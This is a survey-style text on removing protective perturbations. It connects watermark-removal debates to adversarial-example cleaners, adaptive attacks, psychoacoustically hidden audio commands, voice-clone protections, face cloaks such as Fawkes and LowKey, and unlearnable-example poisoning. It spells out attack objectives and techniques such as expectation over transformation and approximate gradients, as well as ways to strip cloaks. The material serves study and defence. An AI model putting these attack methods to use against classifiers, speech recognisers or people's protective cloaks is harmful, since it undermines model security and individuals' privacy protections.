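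Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Why Watermarking is Nonsense* that the steady supply of new marks that resisted the known attacks was an "illusion of progress". Most of the algorithms protect every version of a work within some distance of the marked copy. Herley accepted that this is necessary but argued that it is far from sufficient, because a remover can make any change that leaves something of value. To withstand an opponent, a scheme would have to protect every valuable variation of the work. A film shot from a cinema seat, for instance, differs greatly from the studio's file by any pixel measure, but pirates can still sell it.

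Moulin replied in *Comments on "Why Watermarking is Nonsense"* (2003). He treated the remover's processing as an unknown channel and asked how much computation a detector needs to find a known mark that has passed through it. He also stressed that the embedder and the detector share a key that the remover lacks. On this view, a distortion such as rotation is a search problem. The detector can try many angles, undo each, and test for the mark, though this takes more computation and raises the chance of a false alarm.

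The reply works for distortions that people can describe in advance, like rotations and changes of speed. Herley's objection concerns all the other changes that leave a file valuable, and nobody has a formula for those. An owner who wants to trace ordinary copying can accept this gap, since most people who pass on a file do not try to remove its mark. Herley had the better argument about people determined to remove it, and that argument grew stronger two decades later, when researchers proved that adding noise to a picture and regenerating it removes invisible marks.

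### What carries over to cloaks

A cloak has to survive the same codecs as a watermark, so it too should be placed in the significant components of the image. The spread-spectrum patent notes that "significant" may mean significant to a machine that recognises features. This is important for cloaks because removing one damages the picture if it changes the coarse shapes and strong textures that both people and models rely on, but a remover can discard details that only models respond to without visibly harming the picture.

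The case for robust watermarks carries over less well, because it rests on a reader who has the key. The owner's detector can add up a thousand faint signals because the owner knows the sign of every one. A cloak relies on a similar sum. To a first approximation, a small perturbation δ shifts a model's output by

Σ g·δ

where g is the sensitivity of the output to each pixel value. The protector gives each δ the same sign as its g, so that thousands of tiny effects add up. The model's sensitivities thus do the job of the key, and the protector has to guess them from a surrogate. If all the sensitivities are equally large and the imitator's model agrees with the surrogate about the sign for 60% of the pixel values, the sum falls to a fifth of its full size (60% minus 40%).

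The capacity formulas count the bits that reach a decoder designed together with the watermark, and a watermark needs only a few. A positive capacity does not show whether a perturbation will make a future generator misread a painting.

Someone removing a cloak also has more information than someone removing a watermark. A watermark's owner can keep the key and the detector private, but *How Watermarks Fail*, a post on the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), warns that an adversary with access to a detector can usually defeat the mark. The adversary can take the device apart, or keep altering a file until the detector stops responding. An imitator always has the equivalent of a detector, because the generator's output shows whether a cleaning method has worked.

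Cloaking tools for artists have no secret key, and anyone can usually download one, run it on their own pictures, and compare the files before and after. The protector's only secret is the uncloaked original. A film pirate needs a copy close to the original, but someone copying a style does not, so a cloak has to work on far more altered versions that are still useful to the copier than a watermark did.

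## Compression against adversarial images and sounds, from 2016

Researchers first tested the removal argument on neural networks in work on adversarial examples, several years before artists had cloaks. The attackers add perturbations, as protectors do, and many of the defenders try to remove them. An attacker usually needs one wrong answer from an existing model, while a protector needs wrong answers for years from models not yet built.

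### JPEG as a remedy

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested JPEG compression as a way to remove adversarial perturbations. They used OverFeat, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. OverFeat was trained on JPEG files, so its training included no pictures that JPEG could not produce. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation would probably push a picture outside the set of JPEG images, and that compressing it again might bring it back.

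The perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every colour value by the same amount, ε, in a single step, in whichever direction raises the model's error. OverFeat classified 58% of the original photographs correctly. With ε at 1/255, accuracy fell to 23%, and JPEG compression at quality 75 raised it to 48%. At 5/255, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 from 9% to 17%.

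Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size as JPEG's would have helped. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each perturbed picture, shuffled them to random positions and added them to that picture. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the size of JPEG's changes alone did not explain why it helped.

The rounding step explains much of the pattern. If a perturbation raises or lowers each brightness value by 1 at random, every DCT coefficient changes by about 1. At quality 75, the smallest step in the brightness table is 5, so on plain grey nearly all of the perturbation rounds to zero. Stronger noise partly survives, as in the earlier example with changes of 8 levels.

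JPEG's failures at 5/255 and 10/255 are weak evidence against the removal argument, which covers only changes that people cannot see. Dziugaite and colleagues call even their largest perturbations barely visible to an untrained eye, but they also note that the noise becomes apparent in their sample pictures at both strengths. A faithful codec should keep some of that noise. The result at 1/255 is stronger evidence, since JPEG left accuracy ten points short even though almost nobody would notice the change. Part of that shortfall comes from JPEG itself, which also makes classifiers slightly worse on clean pictures.

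Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, suggests why compression works against weak perturbations. A picture, like any grid of numbers, can be split into a sum of layers, each with a weight called a singular value. A few heavy layers carry most of the picture. A perturbation can shift each weight by no more than the perturbation's own strength, which hardly affects a heavy layer but can swamp a light one. A compressor that keeps only the heavy layers therefore discards most of the perturbation. This holds only if the perturbation is much weaker than every layer the compressor keeps, so the explanation fails when the perturbation budget is large. It is also only an analogy for JPEG, which sorts detail by fineness rather than by weight.

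### Stronger cleaners

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG with four other ways of cleaning images. One rounded each colour value to 3 bits, or eight possible levels. Another averaged the classifier's answers over 30 random crops of the picture. A third discarded half of the pixel values at random and rebuilt the smoothest picture that fitted the rest. The most drastic, image quilting, rebuilt the whole picture from 5×5-pixel patches taken from a library of a million patches of clean photographs, so none of its pixels came from the attacker. The block-replacement attack on watermarks works in a similar way, but takes its blocks from the same picture.

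The attackers in these tests knew the classifier but not the cleaning method. Without cleaning, they fooled the classifier on almost every picture. Averaging over crops brought accuracy back to between 40% and 60%, out of an expected maximum of 76%. Quilting worked best after Guo and colleagues retrained the classifier on quilted pictures. The retrained classifier withstood 80 to 90% of attacks computed on the original, but was about six points less accurate on clean pictures. When the attackers could compute their perturbations on the retrained classifiers, JPEG and 3-bit rounding were weak defenses.

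Guo and colleagues concluded that a good method for removing adversarial perturbations should be random and should give an attacker no usable gradient. JPEG compression gives no usable gradient, but it changes a given picture the same way every time.

Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *ComDefend*, built a codec to remove adversarial perturbations. They regarded an invisible perturbation as redundant information, which compression should discard. One neural network compresses each pixel from 24 bits to 12, and another rebuilds the picture from the compressed code. Jia and colleagues trained both on clean pictures only, so the codec needed no examples of attacks. They wanted a clean picture and its perturbed copy to produce nearly the same code, which is the second step of the removal argument.

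On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten categories, one-step perturbations with a budget of 8/255 cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 20%. ComDefend restored it to 84% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by one point. It was much less effective against perturbations refined over several steps, which cut accuracy to zero. Against these, ComDefend restored accuracy to 41% on CIFAR-10 and to only 12% in a test on larger photographs from ImageNet.

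ComDefend's code uses twelve bits per pixel, far more than the 1.6 that the perceptually tuned JPEG encoder of Jayant and colleagues needed in one example with no visible loss. Its success therefore probably comes more from what its second network learned about clean pictures than from the small size of the code. Jia and colleagues computed every perturbation without taking ComDefend into account, so it is unclear how well it would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

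### Putting the cleaner into the calculation

An attacker who expects compression can include it when computing the perturbation, but JPEG's rounding makes this difficult. The usual programs follow slopes, which measure how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value, and rounding removes that response. If a coefficient divided by its step moves from 2.1 to 2.2, the encoder stores 2 both times.

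Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced the rounding with a curve that stays close to it but has a slope almost everywhere:

smooth(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For 2.4 this curve gives 2.064, where true rounding gives 2, and its slope there is 0.48. It never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. The other lossy part of JPEG, the averaging of neighbouring colours, already has a slope. Shin and Song could therefore treat JPEG and the classifier as one model and compute the perturbation against both.

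They tested the result with ordinary JPEG on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of photographs the classifier still named correctly when each colour value could change by at most 3/255. Lower figures mean a more effective perturbation.

| Perturbation computed for | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
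| Uncompressed pictures | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Quality 50 only | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four cases together | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

A perturbation fitted to quality 50 works almost perfectly at that level but is nearly useless at quality 25. Each quality level has its own step sizes, so a coefficient that just crosses a rounding point at one level may not reach one at another. Fitting the perturbation to all four cases together fixes most of this. At each step of the fitting, the program gives more weight to the case where the perturbation currently works worst.

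When the budget is small, a perturbation computed for several compression qualities together is less effective at a given quality than one computed for that quality alone. At 1/255, a perturbation computed only for quality 25 cut accuracy at that setting to 12.9%, while the combined one cut it only to 27.9%.

Whether a perturbation survives JPEG depends on the attacker's goal as well as the budget. At 9/255, a one-step perturbation that only had to cause some mistake survived without being designed for compression, and accuracy at quality 25 was 16.9%. Perturbations that had to produce one chosen wrong category, refined over ten steps, succeeded 98.3% of the time on uncompressed pictures, 25.5% at quality 75 and 0.3% at quality 25. Designing them to withstand compression raised the last figure to 82.9%. Glaze also steers a model towards a chosen wrong answer, so cloaks of its kind may be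 vulnerable to compression too. The comparison is rough, however, because a cloak can also succeed by pushing a generator only part of the way.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, extended the approach to cleaners that nobody had turned into smooth formulas. Their method runs the real cleaner when computing the model's answer, but assumes the cleaner changes nothing when working backwards to find the slopes. For a cleaner g, a classifier f and a picture x, g(x) is close to x, so the slope of f(g(x)) is roughly the slope of f at g(x). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the cleaner changes a picture too much for this shortcut to work, the attacker can use a smooth approximation of the cleaner in the backward calculation.

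For random cleaners they used a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for the perturbation that works best on average:

maximise the average of L(F(t(x + δ))) over random transformations t

The program samples new transformations at every step and averages the gradients across them. It requires only the range of crops or resizings the defender might use, not the specific one.

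These methods broke most of the defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined nine, of which seven relied on hiding the slopes, and broke six of those seven completely and one partly. The strongest cleaner of Guo and colleagues had kept accuracy above 60%, but the new perturbations reduced it to zero within the smallest perturbation limit that Guo's group had considered.

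Another of the seven defenses resized each picture to a random size and padded it with blank pixels at random. Its designers tested it against a perturbation fitted to a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They thought an attack on the full range would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues showed that the earlier perturbation had overfitted to its set. When they drew new random sizes and positions at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

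PixelDefend was a forerunner of the diffusion models that people now use to remove cloaks. It used a generative model to change a picture into a more probable version of itself. Its reported accuracy under attack was 46%, but an attack using approximate gradients reduced this to 9%.

Poor approximations can make a cleaner look much stronger than it is. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-examined a defence that applied a long random series of distortions to each picture. Its designers had tested it with small neural networks that imitated each distortion. These networks could combine only pixels fewer than 11 places apart, so they could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. The classifier kept 52% accuracy under that test, but only 25% when the attack used exact slopes wherever they existed.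 Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned a defence of this type to be as strong as they could make it, and a better optimiser still cut its accuracy from 70% to 6%.

### The side that moves last

The attackers won these contests largely because they moved last, designing each perturbation to beat a method the defender had already committed to. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. They also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does.

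An attacker who moves after the defender does not always succeed completely. Classifiers trained on perturbed pictures held up best. One kept 47% accuracy under perturbations of about 8/255 against the strongest attacks that Athalye and colleagues tried.

With cloaks, the order is reversed, and the protector has to commit first. The attackers who achieved the 0% and 6% results knew which cleaner they would face, so those results are less encouraging for protectors than they look. In the tests of Guo and Jia, the attackers did not know the cleaner, and their perturbations often failed. A protector's position is closer to theirs.

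A protector can still prepare for ordinary handling. An illustrator who knows that a social network will probably resize and recompress her picture does not need the exact settings, because a program can average over a plausible range of them. Shin and Song's results suggest that this works well when the perturbation budget is not too small. Randomness in the remover's method is not a great obstacle either.

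The protector cannot include a cleaner in the average if they have not thought of it or it does not exist yet. Preparing for more cleaners also leaves less of a fixed budget for each one. The protector can compensate by raising the budget, but this makes the perturbation more visible.

### Sounds below the masking threshold

The first perturbations aimed at speech recognisers were easier to notice than those in pictures. They changed each sample of the recording by no more than a set amount, which added faint but audible noise throughout. Two groups then used the models of human hearing found in audio codecs.

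Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. Their program calculates the hearing thresholds for a recording as an MP3 encoder would. It then adjusts the sound, mostly within those thresholds, until Kaldi transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. It also finds the best moments in the recording to place each part of the new sentence. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes of computing for ten seconds of audio. Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings wrote down the original words and never the hidden ones.

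Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote the hearing model into the quantity that their program minimises:

recognition error + α × average over pitches of max(p − θ, 0)

Here the recognition error measures how far the transcript is from the attacker's sentence, p is the level of the perturbation at one pitch in one short slice of sound, and θ is the masking threshold there. Any part of the perturbation below the threshold adds no penalty, however strong it is in absolute terms.

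Minimising both parts from the start proved difficult, so the attack runs in two stages. It first finds a small perturbation that fools the recogniser, ignoring the hearing model. It then drops the limit on size and pushes the perturbation below the threshold. Every twenty steps it raises α if the perturbation still fools the recogniser, and every fifty steps it lowers α if the perturbation no longer does. The recogniser output the chosen sentence every time, and people in a listening study could hardly detect the change.

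Qin and colleagues also wanted the sound to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. They averaged over simulated rooms with different sizes, echoes and microphone positions, as Athalye and colleagues did over image transformations. They did not achieve the same result in real rooms, and they report that a louder perturbation survives better but is easier to hear.

Audio codecs put their own errors in this same part of a recording, so if the removal argument holds anywhere, it should hold here.

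### Dompteur

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tested the argument most directly, in *DOMPTEUR*. They accepted that attackers would always find perturbations that fool a recogniser, and set out to make those perturbations audible by removing sounds people cannot hear from the recogniser's input.

Their system, named after the French word for a tamer, splits a recording into short slices and each slice into narrow bands of pitch. It applies one rule to every piece:

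keep S(n,k) if S(n,k) > H(n,k) + Φ, otherwise set it to zero

S(n,k) is the strength of the sound in slice n and band k, and H(n,k) is the hearing threshold there, taken from the model in the MPEG-1 audio standard. Φ is a margin in decibels. At Φ = 0 the filter removes what people cannot hear, and at higher values it also removes faint sounds that they can hear. Another filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which speech hardly uses.

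Eisenhofer and colleagues built this into Kaldi and trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech, using about 81 hours of sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. They measured the word error rate, the number of words the recogniser replaces, inserts or drops, as a percentage of the words spoken. Unmodified Kaldi had an error rate of 5.90%. Removing the very low and very high pitches lowered it to 5.55%. Adding the hearing filter at Φ = 0, which removes everything inaudible, raised it to 6.10%, about one more mistake per 500 words than unmodified Kaldi. The strictest setting, Φ = 14, gave 7.83%.

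Filtering the speech raised the unmodified recogniser's error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%, although people should hear little or no difference. In ordinary training, it had learned to rely on parts of the audio that people cannot hear, where an attacker can hide a perturbation. The retrained system did about equally well on filtered and unfiltered speech, with error rates of 6.10% and 6.33%.

The earlier attack, with its perturbation hidden under the threshold, never succeeded against Dompteur. Eisenhofer and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, including both filters, and let the attack compute gradients through them. The attacker tried to turn each of 50 spoken sentences into "send secret financial report", with no limit on the noise. The last column shows how much stronger the speech was than the perturbation in the successful attacks, averaged over 16-millisecond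 slices. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and a negative figure means the perturbation is stronger.

| Recogniser and attack | Successful attacks out of 50 | Speech relative to perturbation (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, perturbation not hidden | 50 | 5.8 |
| Kaldi, perturbation hidden under the threshold | 37 | 8.7 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 |
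| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | none succeeded |

The paper's headline figure is that attackers had to add 24.33 decibels more noise than in the hidden attack on Kaldi, but this averages the only two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12. At Φ = 0, the plain hearing threshold, all 50 attacks worked, with about 5 decibels more noise than the hidden ones. When the starting sound was music, all 50 attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0 again succeeded, and the perturbation was about 3 decibels weaker than the unhidden one against Kaldi. The strong protection therefore comes from deleting sounds that people can hear, which causes about a third more transcription errors at Φ = 14.

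To check what people could hear, Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 participants recruited online to rate versions of speech, music and birdsong recordings from 0 to 100. Each set included the original, a deliberately degraded version, an attack on Kaldi with hiding, and attacks on Dompteur at three values of Φ. Participants could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from the originals and from the attack on Kaldi. Which version they heard accounted for about 76% of the variation in their ratings.

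The filter deletes faint pieces of sound but passes louder ones through unchanged, whereas an ideal codec would also round the louder ones. An attacker could in principle shift a loud piece inaudibly, and the shift would reach the recogniser. The experiments do not show whether enough small shifts could carry a hidden sentence, because the adaptive attacker was allowed to make as much noise as needed.

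The failure of the earlier attack matters more for a voice recording that is already published, because a remover can apply a hearing filter after the protector has finished, with very little loss of accuracy. A protector who expects the filter can design a perturbation that passes through it, but in these tests that perturbation was audible.

### Protecting a voice from cloning

Voice-cloning programs produce new sentences in a person's voice from a sample of their speech, which they usually summarise as a list of numbers describing the speaker. AntiFake, which Yu, Zhai and Zhang published in 2023, alters a recording before its owner posts it so that this description shifts towards a different speaker. It computes the perturbation against several surrogate models at once. In tests on five speech synthesisers, it protected more than 95% of samples, including against programs not used in the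 calculation. The researchers also tested its usability with 24 people.

We can infer little from these results about a cloner who cleans the sample first. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined that case and found that existing purification methods remove a considerable part of the protective perturbations, but the remainder still distorts the cloning model's description of the speaker and makes the clone worse. The third step of the removal argument has the same weakness, because a codec shrinks a perturbation without erasing it.

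Their own method therefore adds a second stage. After an initial clean-up, another model refines the recording using its phonemes, the individual speech sounds that make up the words. The model can use the phoneme at each moment to estimate what clean speech should look like there, which it cannot do from a hearing threshold. The combination defeated the protections more often than earlier purification methods did. The refined recording may sound different from the original, but a cloner can accept that if the voice is right.

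## Face cloaks and unlearnable images, 2020 to 2024

The first cloaks to reach a wide public were for faces. Early in 2020 the *New York Times* reported that a private company, Clearview AI, had collected more than 3 billion online photos and built a face recogniser from them. People cannot attack the recogniser by altering the picture a street camera takes of them, but they can alter the photos they post, which the recogniser uses as its reference for what they look like.

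### Moving a face in feature space

A face recogniser turns each photo into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and places photos of the same person close together. To identify a new photo, it looks for the nearest labelled ones. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, from the group that later built Glaze, used this to mislead it. Their program picks a stranger whose photos lie far from the user's. For each of the user's photos x it takes a photo x_T of the stranger and solves

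minimise distance(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) + λ × max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

Here Φ is the part of a surrogate recogniser that computes feature vectors, and |δ| is the change in the picture's visible structure, measured by DSSIM. The budget ρ is 0.007, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it.

When a company trains a face recogniser on scraped photos that have been cloaked, the recogniser learns to associate the user with features close to a stranger's. A later, uncloaked photo of her has her real features, so the recogniser identifies her as whoever else has the closest match. The protection therefore depends on the recogniser including other people whose features are close to hers. Cloaking protected the user 68% of the time with two people in the recogniser, and over 99% of the time with more than six.

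When the surrogate matched the tracker's feature extractor, the recogniser never identified the user. Protection dropped when the two differed, but Shan and colleagues restored it to at least 95% by computing the cloaks on surrogates they had trained to resist small perturbations. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of a team member to three commercial services and tested each service on 32 uncloaked photos. The ordinary cloak worked every time against Microsoft's service, 34% of the time against Amazon's, and never against that of Face++, a Chinese company. The cloak computed on the more resistant surrogates worked every time against all three.

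JPEG compression at qualities from 5 to 95 lowered the cloak's protection, but it lowered the recogniser's accuracy on everyone else by more. Blurring reduced the recogniser's normal accuracy by up to 18% and left protection above 98%. The most effective countermeasure was a recogniser trained at length to resist perturbations, which cut protection to 64%. The user could restore 100% protection by raising the perturbation budget above 0.01, but this made the cloak more visible.

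Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, thought these tests too easy, since the trial on commercial services had used a gallery of only 50 pictures. Their own tool has no stranger to aim for. It pushes the photo as far as possible from where it started:

maximise average over f of ½[‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖f(x) − f(G(x′))‖²] − α × LPIPS(x, x′)

Each f is one of four surrogate recognisers, including its face detection and alignment steps, and G blurs the picture slightly. The blurred term makes the program use broad changes that a denoiser would leave in place. The LPIPS term limits the visible damage.

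Cherepanova and colleagues protected 100 people in a collection of celebrity photos. The Amazon gallery also contained a million photos of other people. A search counts as a "top 50" success when the right person is among the 50 closest matches, which may be enough for police drawing up a list of suspects.

| Service and test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
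| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Saving the LowKey pictures as JPEGs raised Amazon's top-50 rate only to 3.8% and Microsoft's rate to 0.2%. LowKey's changes are visible, however, so this result is not a counterexample to the removal argument. Cherepanova and colleagues write that LowKey alters skin texture and adds spots, and that Fawkes leaves marks resembling moustaches or lines on the nose. A faithful codec should keep such marks. When they increased the weight on LPIPS from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the images more attractive, Amazon's top-50 rate rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. LowKey was also weaker on full-size photos, where Amazon's top-50 rate was still 32.5% at LowKey's strongest setting. They concluded that fooling the best recognisers may be impossible without visible changes.

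### Waiting for a better recogniser

Shan and colleagues admitted that Fawkes was not future-proof but expected cloaks to improve as recognisers did. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued that improvement would not help, because developers can adapt their recognisers after people have published their cloaked photos.

"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes a game between users and a facial recognition company. In each round, users post perturbed photos and the company adds them to its collection. The company may change its training method and apply the new one to everything it has stored, but users can change their cloaking tool only for photos they have not yet posted. If the company finds a method that resists the cloaks of earlier years, it can train on the old photos and ignore newer ones until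 it can handle those as well. Faces change slowly, and a recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30. A cloak therefore has to defeat every training method discovered while the person is still recognisable from the photo.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used photos of 530 celebrities to test two ways the company could defeat cloaking. In each trial, one of 20 people cloaked all the photos the company would collect, and the recogniser then tried to name that person in uncloaked photos. WebFace, an ordinary recogniser, failed to identify cloaked users in 55 to 77% of photos, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

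The quicker way is to train on cloaked faces. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a company can run them on photos of people it already knows. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for 265 of the celebrities and trained the recogniser to give the same name to a clean photo and its cloaked copy. The retrained model made no more errors on other people's cloaked photos than it did on the average user. This is easier than the usual training against adversarial examples because the perturbation never changes, whereas the attacker can usually respond to each new version of the model.

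The company could also train a detector on cloaked and clean photos of a few people. The detector identified cloaked photos of other people with 99.8% precision and recall. The company could use it to throw away cloaked photos and keep any clean ones, and the police could use it to find people who are trying to hide.

The slower way to defeat cloaks is to wait for newer recognisers, which requires no knowledge of the cloaks. The original Fawkes, version 0.3 of July 2020, substantially raised errors only on the surrogate model it had been computed against. Version 1.0 of April 2021 fooled its new surrogate every time and also worked on several established recognisers, but it failed against the newer MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser based on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built this recogniser by training CLIP further on faces,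 then averaging the weights of the original and retrained versions. It correctly identified 92% of uncloaked faces and had a 16% error rate on people protected by LowKey.

MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so these cloaks failed against models that already existed. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that cloaks become less effective as newer models come out. The face experiments do show that a cloak may not work on a model unlike its surrogates.

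In a separate test, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured the effect of time more directly. They took four image classifiers available in 2015, computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255 that fooled all four, and showed the perturbed pictures to classifiers from later years. The table gives a selection of the results, as the share of pictures each model classified correctly.

| Classifier | Date | Clean pictures | Perturbed pictures |
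|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| ResNeXt, trained with weak labels | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ResNeXt, semi-supervised | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-16) | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The decline is uneven, and the 2020 transformer still lost 26 points. But a company can choose the model that works best for it, and the best available model recovered more of the pictures in later years.

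Users cannot restore their protection by switching to a newer tool. When a user had cloaked half of her photos with the old Fawkes and half with the new one, a recogniser that the new version always fooled on its own had an error rate of only 6%. A single uncloaked photo among the cloaked ones also broke the protection. Most people had uncloaked photos online before any cloaking tool existed, and a company can match new faces against those.

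A protector could give every user a secret random element, so that training on one person's cloaks would not help against another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider this an open problem and point out that it would not stop a company that waits for better recognisers. They acknowledge that their experiments may have made the company's task easier by using tidy data and only one cloaking user per trial. But the faces were already cropped and aligned, which helped the cloaks because they did not have to survive unknown preprocessing. The researchers propose legislation as the remedy. Their argument assumes that recognisers will keep improving in ways that make old perturbations fail. The 2015 experiment supports this only for perturbations that were not designed to last.

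In these experiments, the photos kept their cloaks, but a different model responded less to the perturbation. Someone trying to defeat a cloak can therefore switch models, which does not depend on any codec.

### An easy pattern to learn

Face cloaks are meant to make a model learn the wrong thing about one person, while unlearnable examples are meant to stop it from learning anything useful. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) did this by reducing the model's error during training. When a picture leaves no error to correct, training barely changes the model, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

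Their program trains a surrogate network for a few steps, then adjusts the noise on every picture to lower the network's error further, and repeats until the error is almost zero:

minimise over θ and δ: average of L(f(x + δ), y), with no value of δ above 8/255

Here θ is the network's parameters and y is the image's correct category. Both parts of the calculation reduce the error. The noise can differ for each image or be the same for all images in a category.

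A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified about 95% of new images correctly. Accuracy fell to 19.9% when each training image had its own noise, and to 16.4% when all images in a category shared one pattern. Guessing gives 10%. The noise also worked on other types of network. On 100 categories of larger ImageNet photos, one pattern per category cut accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%.

Random noise with one pattern per category also misled the network, but only in the later stages of training, so a trainer could avoid the effect by stopping early. Error-minimising noise worked throughout training.

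Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Availability attacks create shortcuts*, explain why such faint noise has so much effect. The noise patterns for different categories are almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the pixel values can tell them apart. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that every picture of a ship carries the same pattern of +8 and −8 in random order. A program that multiplies each value by the sign of the pattern at that position and adds the results gets 3,072 × 8, or about 24,600, from the noise. If the picture's own values typically lie 60 levels from the average, they contribute only about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300, with a random sign. The noise therefore contributes about seven times as much to the sum as the picture does, even though it is invisible at any one pixel.

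The same addition let a watermark's owner find a mark under heavy noise. The owner needed a secret key, whereas the protector wants the network to learn the key, which happens in ordinary training because the key is the easiest way to reduce the error. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, by Yu and colleagues, tested this explanation with separable noise made without a surrogate model. This synthetic noise, which was built from small patches and had a typical size of 6/255, was also highly effective.

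The protection depends on how much of the training data it covers. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the network reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when trained on only the unprotected 20%. The protected pictures added little, but the network still worked well.

Protective perturbations may be enough for a person hiding among millions. Huang and colleagues protected 50 people in a face dataset and left 10,525 unprotected. The recogniser named the protected people correctly 16% of the time and the others 86%. However, it could still tell fairly well whether two clean photos showed the same protected person, because it had learned from the unprotected people's photos how to compare faces. Companies usually identify faces by this kind of comparison.

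Noise that raises a model's error can also protect pictures. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) uses a trained model to create noise that pushes each picture towards a chosen wrong category. In the same face test, this cut recognition of the protected people to 8%, half the rate under Huang and colleagues' method.

### Greyscale and JPEG

Huang and colleagues already knew that adversarial training, which means training a network on pictures perturbed to fool it, brought accuracy back to 79%, but this takes far more computing than ordinary training. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) showed that compressing the pictures before training gave a similar result. Simple compression weakened all 12 kinds of noise the paper tested and restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 82% on average.

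How well each kind of compression worked depended on the surrogate model used to generate the noise. Lightly trained surrogates, like the one Huang and colleagues used, tend to produce broad patches of colour. Against that noise, converting the pictures to greyscale restored accuracy to about 93%, and JPEG restored it to about 82%. Fully trained surrogates produce finer patterns. Against the noise from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, greyscale left accuracy at about 9%, while JPEG raised it to about 84%. The JPEG setting was harsh enough to lower accuracy on clean pictures by about nine points, so at 84% JPEG had removed almost all of the noise's effect.

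Greyscale conversion keeps only brightness, which depends more on green than on red and blue combined. If a patch of noise raises red and blue by 8 levels and lowers green by 8, its brightness changes by only 1.4 levels. A fine pattern that changes all three colours equally keeps its full strength.

JPEG, by contrast, removes fine noise more readily than broad changes in brightness. At quality 10, the libjpeg library multiplies the standard step sizes by five, so the smallest brightness step is 50. Fine noise of 8 levels changes each coefficient by about 8, which seldom changes the stored number. A broad patch that brightens a whole block by 8 levels changes the average-brightness coefficient by 64. The step there is 80, so the stored number changes in about 80% of blocks. At 16 levels, the coefficient changes by 128 and the stored number changes in every block.

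JPEG's failures fit this calculation. It did not remove error-minimising noise at a budget of 16/255. On ImageNet photos, it was also inadequate against a version of that noise hardened to survive adversarial training, and against the synthetic patches of Yu and colleagues. All three consist mostly of broad patterns, which JPEG stores more precisely than fine ones. On a large photo, one of the synthetic patches can cover many JPEG blocks, shifting each by a uniform amount.

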